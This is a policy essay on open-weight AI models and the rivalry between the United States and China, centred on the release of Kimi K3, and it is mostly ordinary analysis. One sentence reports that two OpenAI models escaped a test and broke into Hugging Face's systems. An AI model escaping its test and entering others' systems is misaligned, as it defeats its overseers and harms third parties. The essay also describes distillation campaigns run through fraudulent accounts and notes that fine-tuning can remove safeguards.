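# Open-weight AI releases: national rivalry or international policy

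## What an open-weight release is and why it crosses borders

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download it, and anyone with enough computing power can run it, change it and share the changed version. More than half of the large general-purpose models on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *AI openness*, and companies in the United States, China and France led their development.

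Open-weight releases have also become a concern for governments. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, an August 2026 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), described an American administration weighing whether to put Chinese open models under closer scrutiny. By then, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies had published a letter warning Washington against "premature restrictions". Much of this argument treats a release as a move in a contest between the United States and China. But weights published in Beijing or Seattle work just as well in Lagos or São Paulo, and no government can recall them, so there is also a case for treating releases as a question of international policy. Which view fits better depends partly on what the developer releases and what it keeps.

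### From closed service to open source

A language model computes its answers by multiplying and adding very long lists of numbers. The weights are the numbers in that calculation that training gradually adjusts until the output is good. After training, they are stored in a set of files. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles out these files because they carry the result of a very resource-intensive process. Anyone who has them can run and retrain the model without repeating that process.

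The developer of a closed model keeps the files. Customers use a website or an application programming interface (API, a channel for other companies' software) to send requests to the developer's computers and get answers. The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them, block a customer or shut down the service. A government with authority over the developer can force a shutdown. According to Stanford HAI, a US Commerce Department order made Anthropic take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline.

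In full open source, at the other end of the range, the developer publishes the weights, the training data and the code, so outsiders can rebuild the model and find out why it behaves as it does. Most "open" releases include much less than this. James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute, says of weights published alone: "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." His institute counts a release as open source only if it includes the training code, the tooling and either the data or an auditable account of it.

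The missing training data is a serious loss for scientists, but it matters much less to someone worried about misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and retrain the model. In everyday usage, people call open-weight models "open-source" too. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), for example, used the label for a model whose developer did not publish its training data.

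Published weights come with a licence, which sets out what the copyright holder allows. The MIT licence is among the most permissive. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute, sublicense and sell the material, free of charge and for any purpose, provided that every copy keeps the copyright notice and the text of the permission. It also disclaims any warranty. Some developers forbid certain uses in their licences, but these restrictions are effective only if they can be enforced. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

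### The release of Kimi K3, step by step

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, began with a closed model. That model drew so little interest that the company published the weights of its later ones, according to Interconnected, a technology policy newsletter. On 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing), Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights. In the announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot acknowledged that the model trailed the strongest closed models of the day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but ranked it above every other model the company had tested.

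For the next eleven days K3 was in practice a closed model. Customers could use it only through Moonshot's own apps and API, and nobody outside the company could yet inspect, modify or run it, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot controlled all access, and three days after the launch it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

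On 27 July Moonshot uploaded K3's weights to Hugging Face, an American site that serves as the main public library of AI models. This was the last step that Moonshot controlled alone. Until then it could still test the model for dangerous abilities, train safeguards into it, or delay or cancel the release. Moonshot also chose the licence, which opens with a grant that closely follows the MIT wording, then adds two commercial conditions. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Use inside an organisation is exempt from both conditions.

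Copies spread within hours. 财联社's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial newswire Cailian Press, lists companies that announced support for K3 on the day of the upload: Huawei and Alibaba Cloud in China, and abroad Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, which rent out computing for AI. The same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found seven companies already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot could still have deleted its Hugging Face page to stop new downloads from there, but that would not have removed the copies in other people's data centres.

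Anyone with a copy can alter it. One common change is compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on less hardware, usually with some loss of accuracy. Moonshot had done much of this itself by training K3 to work with four-bit weights. Four bits are half a byte, so 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which is most of the 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face. At the sixteen bits that many models use, the same weights would take up 5.6 terabytes.

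Another change is fine-tuning, further training that alters how the model behaves. It can teach a model a trade or a language, and it can remove safeguards, sometimes without the user intending it. Companies also use one model's output to train another. Fortune (2026) reports that American companies have used earlier Kimi models in developing their own products. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Moonshot has no technical means of preventing any of this and may never learn of it.

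Moonshot keeps most of its leverage over the companies that host the model for paying customers. Interconnected calls the 20-million-dollar threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, so nearly all of them need a contract with Moonshot. A contract may also give American regulators a transaction to forbid, which a download alone might not. Hosts can then pass restrictions on to their customers. Databricks, an American data company, forbids its customers to use Kimi models to build or improve anything that competes with those models. The K3 licence contains no such ban, so a firm that downloads the files and runs them on its own machines may use them this way. Moonshot's only remaining recourse against such a firm is a copyright claim, and it probably cannot identify the firm.

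### Free to download, costly to run

Few people can run K3 on their own machines. The model consists largely of 896 blocks called experts, and it uses 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). According to Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*, 104 billion parameters are active at any moment, a small fraction of the total. This saves computation but does not save memory in the same way, because the next token may need different experts and the hardware has to keep all of them quickly accessible. Moonshot recommends linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. A smaller installation is possible, as Dell's catalogue lists one Dell data-centre server as compatible, but this is still equipment for companies, universities and governments.

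Everyone else pays a host to run the model. Moonshot charges 15 dollars for a million tokens of output, which Fortune compares with 50 dollars for Claude Fable 5 and 87 cents for V4, from Moonshot's Chinese rival DeepSeek. An open model is therefore not necessarily cheap to use, and when most people reach it through a host, the hosts keep much of the practical control.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI in the world within a year or less. If that pattern holds, K3 itself will be too large for home computers, but smaller models with its abilities will soon run on them.

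### What a release changes

Most of the debate is about three properties of a release. The first is that it cannot be undone. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", whereas one government order took Fable 5 offline. Some users see this permanence as the main attraction. *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5”*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 智东西, quotes the founder of a North American AI start-up who called K3 a local version of Fable 5 and urged people to download it so that nobody could ever take it away from them. But if someone later finds a dangerous ability in the model, the developer cannot withdraw it, and can only publish a safer successor without being able to make people switch.

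The developer also cannot monitor what people do with the model. A responsible host may catch abuse by its own customers, but each host sees only its share of the traffic, and nobody sees what happens on private machines. Özcan and colleagues explain that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring these models after release is so difficult. Modified copies add to the problem because they may circulate under other names and behave differently from the model that was tested.

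A release affects people in countries that had no say in it. Moonshot decided in Beijing, under Chinese law, to publish K3. The American delivery company DoorDash had already given simple tasks to an earlier Kimi model. A ministry or hospital in a third country can adapt an open model to local needs and run it on data too sensitive to send abroad, without asking Moonshot or the Chinese or US government. Someone may also use an open model to carry out a cyberattack on a person in yet another country. Withholding weights affects people abroad too, because it deprives them of a tool without giving them a vote. These foreign effects are the main reason to doubt that release is purely a domestic matter, though they do not by themselves show that governments could agree on anything better.

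### The strongest open models in December 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot still has the leading open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Sebastian Raschka (2026), an AI researcher and author. Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. By this measure, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, was 177 days behind, about three months more than K3.1 Pro.

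Epoch AI found a similar gap using its own index. Open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the gap of about three months it found in October 2025. The four-month figure is its latest overall estimate, but it dates from May, before K3.

Both numbers probably understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index in October to rely mostly on private material, the gap between the best closed model and K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. The next-best open models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored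 26 points below the leader and also below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The lag also varies by subject (Epoch puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities), and laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Three or four months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag in general ability on the usual tests, but it is based on very few releases, several from one company in Beijing.

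A lag this short gives governments little time between when an ability first appears in a closed model and when anyone can download and keep a model that has it. They face two separate choices. The first is whether powerful weights should be open or restricted. The second is whether to decide that nationally, based partly on how the country compares with its rivals, or internationally, with the same rules for every developer. Some advocates of openness want their own country to publish the best models so that the rest of the world builds on them. Others want open models to be infrastructure that all countries share. Among those who favour limits, some want their government to restrict open models, especially a rival's, on national security grounds, while others want common release rules that would bind American and Chinese developers alike.

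## Open release as a national strategy in the United States and China

A government that wants its country's models published usually expects to gain from their use abroad. Foreign engineers learn the model, build products around it and wait for the next version. In theory, some of them eventually buy the country's other technology too, and its choices about how AI should behave become the default worldwide. Officials in Washington and Beijing have both endorsed versions of this theory, though from very different positions.

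### The American case

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Trump administration issued that July under the title "Winning the Race", has a short section on open models. It first describes their benefits at home. Start-ups can use an open model without depending on a closed provider, businesses and agencies can run it on data they cannot send to one, and academics need weights for rigorous experiments. The plan then argues that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and that "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". It concludes that America needs leading open models "founded on American values".

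The plan's measures are modest compared with its ambition. It leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It recommends a better financial market for computing time, so that start-ups do not have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. It also recommends more computing for academics and meetings to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. None of these measures pays anyone to train an open model. Even so, Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

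Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta made a fuller case a year later in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July that now has more than 230 signatories. They mainly argue that a country leads in AI more by using good models in every sector than by owning the single best one. With open weights, a hospital or factory can run a small specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for problems that need a frontier model.

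The signatories also expect more competition and lower prices. Many companies can adapt and host the same weights, so competition extends beyond developers to chips, cloud services and applications. Customers also gain control, because they can keep their data, switch hosts and own whatever they add to the model through fine-tuning. The signatories ask Washington for computing and shared datasets for start-ups and researchers, and for laws that separate ordinary distillation (training one model on another's outputs) from unlawful copying of closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or applications, which sell better when models are cheap, while closed laboratories stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones.

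Most of these benefits do not depend on the model being American. A factory in Ohio that runs Kimi K3 on rented servers gets the low price, the choice of hosts and the control over its data, even though a company in Beijing trained the model. The arguments about spread, competition and control are good reasons to let Americans use open models from anywhere. Only the argument about influence, which is central to the Action Plan, is a reason for a country to want others to adopt its own models.

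Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that anyone can write a harness for an open model, the surrounding software that turns it into a product for a particular job, whereas a closed provider will build only a few. Open models can also run inside a car or a search-and-rescue drone, where a delay of a few tens of milliseconds may be too long. If American rules penalise open models, the commentary argues, closed companies will be protected at home while other countries take the lead in open ones. It concludes that the United States has to build better models, because users everywhere will choose the best one regardless of its origin.

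Brookings cites electric cars as a warning. Steep American tariffs on Chinese vehicles left American buyers with higher prices and less choice, and helped Chinese makers dominate other markets sooner. The comparison with open-weight AI is weaker than it looks, because a Chinese carmaker earns money on every car it exports, while Moonshot earns nothing from most copies of K3.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, argues that developers start with Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, or with DeepSeek partly because they cannot tell when, or whether, an American company will publish its next open model. Leading American laboratories keep even their old models closed, partly because they fear distillation. But the same laboratories want Congress to grant them a safe harbour from antitrust law, so that they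 can cooperate against theft and other security threats without facing liability for collusion.

The three authors propose that, in exchange for the safe harbour, a laboratory should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Cloud companies would then compete to host those models, and prices would fall towards the cost of computing, as they already do for Chinese models. The proposal is one of the few that give a closed laboratory a reason to publish, but laboratories can decline the bargain, and those furthest ahead have the most to lose by accepting it.

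### The Chinese case

Chinese companies publish weights partly because they are short of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had five per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. The four largest American technology companies spent at least 350 billion dollars on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than 40 billion.

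A laboratory with few chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving customers, and Moonshot's pause on new K3 subscriptions showed how quickly customers can use up the supply. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of these customers on their own hardware, including American chips that the laboratory may not be able to buy. Developers around the world also improve the model at their own expense. However, open release helps the laboratory train its next model only by freeing chips that would otherwise serve customers.

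Cheung and Wang see a second benefit for China's chipmakers. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. When the weights of a popular model are public, Huawei or any smaller chipmaker can tune its own chips and software to that model, which makes customers less dependent on CUDA. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their hardware the day it came out. In August 2025, DeepSeek had released a model in a number format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips.

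Support on the day of release suggests that the chipmakers had the model files in advance. If so, that support came partly from private cooperation. The benefit to Chinese chipmakers is also limited so far. China cannot make enough chips, and it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes only days, so using a popular Chinese model does not yet require buying Chinese hardware.

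The Beijing company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) gives the clearest account of the commercial motive. It kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs its product and generative-AI strategy, said in an interview that the leadership changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, in January 2025. R1 had shown that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its API and partnerships. A company should "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it", Li said. Zhipu also had little choice abroad, because American customers "just don't accept your API" when the company behind it is Chinese. Open weights ease that distrust because buyers can run the model without sending data to China.

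Companies seek revenue from open models in different ways. Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud business. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek has no large cloud of its own and has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues thought it too early to tell how lucrative any of these strategies would be. Moonshot charges for its API, and Sharma cites reports that this revenue has tripled since K3's release.

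Some Chinese companies have kept models closed. ByteDance does so with its Doubao models, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen 3 Max. In January 2026, Chinese media reported a split inside Alibaba, where engineers wanted to publish everything while managers gave more priority to API income. In July, days after K3's announcement, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

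#### How much of this is the state's plan

The Chinese government has promoted "open source" in AI since its 2017 development plan, but companies seem to have led the move to open weights. Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support and received an invitation from Premier Li Qiang only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. The state's larger contributions were engineers, research funding and computing infrastructure. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who has visited many of the laboratories, thinks they opened their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley.

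Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks Beijing has even less of a plan. In a post on X that onusoz (2026) reproduced in full, Ball guessed that three-quarters of the explanation was "strategic blindness" to how powerful AI would become. He attributed the remaining quarter to China's habit of exporting aggressively and to a shortage of chips for serving customers, which would make open release an accidental result of American export controls.

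On 17 July 2026, the day of Ball's post, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Lambert took this as a direct commitment to open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees. The line comes from the first of the speech's four points, and in the second Xi told governments to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Chinese leaders have paired development with security in this way for years, and Webster concludes that they have not yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

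Webster's reading fits the text better. The text also counts against Ball's reading, because Xi closed with a call for better measures against loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with the blindness Ball describes. Chinese scholars and officials are already discussing limits on the most capable models.

Some Chinese writers also expect open models to give China influence over other countries' rules. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt a strong open model will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with it, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". The American Action Plan uses nearly the same reasoning about spreading American values.

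### What the adoption figures count

Anyone may copy an open-weight model, so researchers cannot count its users directly and rely on indirect measures such as downloads. The most cited figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Chinese models had taken the lead in summer 2025.

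The Chinese lead in downloads comes mainly from small models, and mainly from Alibaba. The figures count every request for a model's files, so a company's automatic tests may add thousands of downloads of the same small model, while a bank that downloads a large one and stores it adds only one. About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of K3's size. Alibaba's Qwen, which comes in many small sizes, accounts for roughly four-fifths of the Chinese total. When Lambert and Brand compared large models only with others of their size, two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, did exceptionally well, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse than the norm.

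The size of the lead also depends on what the researcher includes. Across all of Hugging Face, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8 per cent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put the Chinese share at 41 per cent, according to 龙玥's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

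Derivatives, the modified models that people upload, come closer to measuring influence because someone has chosen a model and worked on it. Chinese models were the base for 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026. Lambert and Brand rely on uploaders to name the parent model, and they cannot count models that companies fine-tune and keep private. They include a derivative once it has six downloads, so a student's experiment counts as much as a product with a million users.

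OpenRouter's traffic gives a partial view of which models people use. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of its nine busiest models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). One DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion tokens, almost a third of the platform's total. OpenRouter's figures exclude traffic that goes directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, as well as traffic from the big clouds, consumer apps and private servers.

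Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that by November, 79 per cent of the tokens were used by software agents that call a model repeatedly and reread their earlier work each time. One busy agent can use more tokens than a large number of people asking questions.

Spending records look quite different from download counts. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) draws on payments by American businesses that use the company's financial software. In June 2026, 5.8 per cent of those that spent anything on AI paid a model-serving platform, which offers open and Chinese models among many others. The July figure was 6.1 per cent, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Ramp acknowledges that this is an imperfect proxy. A business may use such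 a platform only for closed models, and one that runs downloaded weights on its own machines pays no platform. Still, the error would have to be very large to turn 6 per cent into the dominance that download counts suggest.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million academic articles for language models that researchers had used, excluding those they only mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44 per cent used an open-weight family, and about three-fifths of those used a Chinese one.

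Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for differences such as field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of papers with an author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. Twice as many papers in the second group, 18.5 per cent, used other open models. Papers lag behind practice by months, and scientists are not typical users. But global totals for Chinese models evidently include a great deal of use within China, which is little evidence of influence abroad.

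### From adoption to national advantage

Even if Chinese models lead in actual use abroad, China gains only if that use brings it money, recognition or leverage, and it can lose all three.

The first loss from open release is revenue. By late November open-weight models were processing 78 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, but closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending, earning roughly ten times as much per token. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports a similar split at Vercel, another company that routes requests to models, where open weights had 29 per cent of the tokens and less than 4 per cent of the spending in June. Even the little that customers pay for open models goes first to the host, which is often American. The K3 licence, with its separate agreements for large hosts, is an attempt to recover some of this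 money.

Chinese developers can also lose credit for their models when other companies modify them. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. To investigate, Hugging Face used what Brookings calls "Nvidia's open weight GLM-5.2 NVFP4 model", which Nvidia had compressed from a model trained by Zhipu. Cursor's agent, which draws on Kimi, is a similar case. Users who never learn that a model came from China can hardly think better of the country because of it. Some influence may survive the change of name, since Chinese developers train a degree of political discipline into the weights, though whoever modifies the model can try to train it out.

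Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, takes the risk of leverage most seriously. She compares it with Huawei, which sold subsidised network equipment around the world until many countries could not easily do without it. Congress first set aside 1.9 billion dollars to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and the approved costs later reached 4.98 billion. A weight file does not make users dependent on its maker in this way, but Sharma expects dependence to come from what surrounds the file, such as Chinese cloud services, chips and training courses, and above all from the next release, which users do not yet have.

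Sharma grants that the dependence is still shallow, since a ministry can retrain on an American model next quarter. The record of switching supports her. In January 2024, 58 per cent of new derivatives were based on European models, and nearly all of those used models from the French company Mistral. Two years later, the European share was 4 per cent. Meta's Llama peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent. Both Europe and Meta lost users once a better free model appeared. Qwen may lose them too, unless Chinese companies can tie their models to hardware or services that are harder to replace.

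A country can still gain from open release without locking anyone in. It attracts talent and investment, gains a market for its cloud companies, and denies a rival the same position. But these gains last only while its models stay among the best, so the country has to keep paying for expensive training runs that bring in little direct income.

### The dispute over investment

Ball's main objection rests on that expense. He wrote in July that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter further capital spending on AI. If anyone can have a model nearly as good as the best for the price of running it, investors will hesitate to fund a better one. Ball thinks a world dominated by open models could well end in "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as a public good. He recalled that while he was in government, people had lobbied him for a federally funded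 data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

Lambert, who favours open models, accepts the economic half of this argument. In his account, strong open models cut the margins of closed laboratories, leaving them less profit to put into the next model. Investors also lower their estimates of what the laboratories will eventually be worth, which makes raising money harder. Lambert expects this to delay the most powerful models somewhat, and he welcomes the delay because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities. Meanwhile, cheap, adaptable models spread AI through the rest of the economy. Ball and Lambert disagree mainly about whether slower progress at the frontier is a loss.

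Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research centre, rejects the objection outright. Stout (2026) replies in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that "a commodity is not communism", since open-source software is also a public good and private companies supply it. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, yet it became the foundation of Android and most cloud computing, and the profits moved to the products built on it. Stout also argues, against Ball, that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones. If customers switch, the best models were not worth their price, and losing that business is ordinary competition.

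The second half of the dilemma overlooks that customers may value a frontier model highly and still stop paying once a free one matches it four months later. If the free model owes part of its ability to the closed model's outputs, as the White House alleges of K3, the customers' choice shows only that copying is cheaper than inventing, which is the usual reason for having patents. Stout proposes that laboratories guard their APIs better, which would help against distillation but not against a rival that catches up on its own. Both Ball and Lambert doubt that distillation explains K3. Linux is also an awkward precedent, because its contributors could build it piece by piece, whereas a frontier model needs an enormous investment before anyone can use it.

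However, open models are less of a free substitute for closed ones than Ball's argument requires. Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that a company hosting an open model pays more for computing as its sales grow. A closed laboratory can compete on price if its models use fewer tokens per task or it runs its chips more efficiently. Ball himself found K3 "very token hungry" and was not sure that it was cheap to run.

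So far the spending data support Stout's view. Of the businesses in Ramp's data that used model-serving platforms in June, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The median business in this group spent 248 dollars per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median business that bought any AI. These companies seem to be adding cheap models to expensive ones. Ramp also saw none of the broad price cuts it would expect if the American laboratories were losing much business. Those figures predate K3, but closed models still received most of the spending on OpenRouter in November. These data don't settle Ball's claim, which is about what investors expect over the next five years.

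Stout concedes that a more plausible complaint is that China is dumping, or selling below cost to damage a foreign industry. He considers even this complaint nearly self-defeating, because a predator has to raise its prices later to recover its losses, and nobody can raise the price of a file that people already have. That is a good argument about a company, but a government may be content to recover nothing, or to recover its losses elsewhere, through sales of chips and cloud services or through the damage to American laboratories. Webster lists the challenge to those laboratories' high prices among the reasons open models appeal to Beijing.

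Open release would cost leading American laboratories much more revenue than Chinese ones. Ball and Li Zixuan agree that few foreigners would buy a second-best closed model from China, so a Chinese laboratory loses little by publishing its model. OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving away what they sell. American advocates of open models therefore need another source of money, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes the federal budget. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to any American developer whose open model met set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. The laboratories would stay private and keep competing, but Ball was right that some advocates of open models would ask the state to pay.

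## The case for national restrictions on open-weight models

A government can welcome open models in general and still want to keep out a rival's models or hold back the most powerful of its own. The US government has mostly considered keeping Chinese models out, while the Chinese government has considered holding back its own. Officials may have any of four aims, which they often conflate: to deny a rival country AI capabilities, to protect their companies' intellectual property from copying, to protect people at home from insecure or politically biased models, and to keep dangerous abilities away from anyone of any nationality who would misuse them.

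A measure that serves one of these aims can be useless for another. Cutting Moonshot off from American chips may delay its next model, but it doesn't help a company whose software already runs on the current one. Removing a Chinese model from government computers may make those computers safer, but a criminal abroad can still use it.

### The distillation dispute

The intellectual property case is about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's closed model without permission.

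Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about one per cent, to DeepSeek, the company that American officials have since restricted most.

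Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It alleges that the companies got access through resellers, which spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Moonshot's prompts focused on coding, tool use and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which yields training data for a reasoning model. It also asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could guide another model's training.

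Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. These claims are specific, but outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust, because Anthropic described its logs without publishing them and competes with all three companies.

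The US government soon made the same accusation. In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, sent agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly Chinese actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, days after Moonshot announced K3, Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026).

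Kratsios also defended "legitimate AI distillation" as vital to open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* suggests that this distinction would let the administration act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. The same article quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT.

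On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American AI models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account so far. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) quotes the advisory as saying that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

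#### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the accusation against Moonshot on 27 July. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) argues that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them, and that some already lead the world. It says there is no evidence or legal basis for the charge, and that Washington is applying a double standard because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

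The argument from speed is not very strong. A short interval leaves little time to train on the newest American model, but a Chinese laboratory could have been learning from earlier ones all along, and according to Anthropic, MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new model. The charge of a double standard is stronger, since Thinking Machines did use Kimi K2.5 to generate training data. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbade the conduct it alleges.

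#### How much distillation explains

Even if every allegation is true, it is unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures, which by October covered seven laboratories, measure its contribution. Lambert and Ball both doubt that distillation explains K3. Billions of tokens are also few compared with the trillions used to train a large model, although a model learns far more from a frontier model's worked solution than from ordinary text of the same length.

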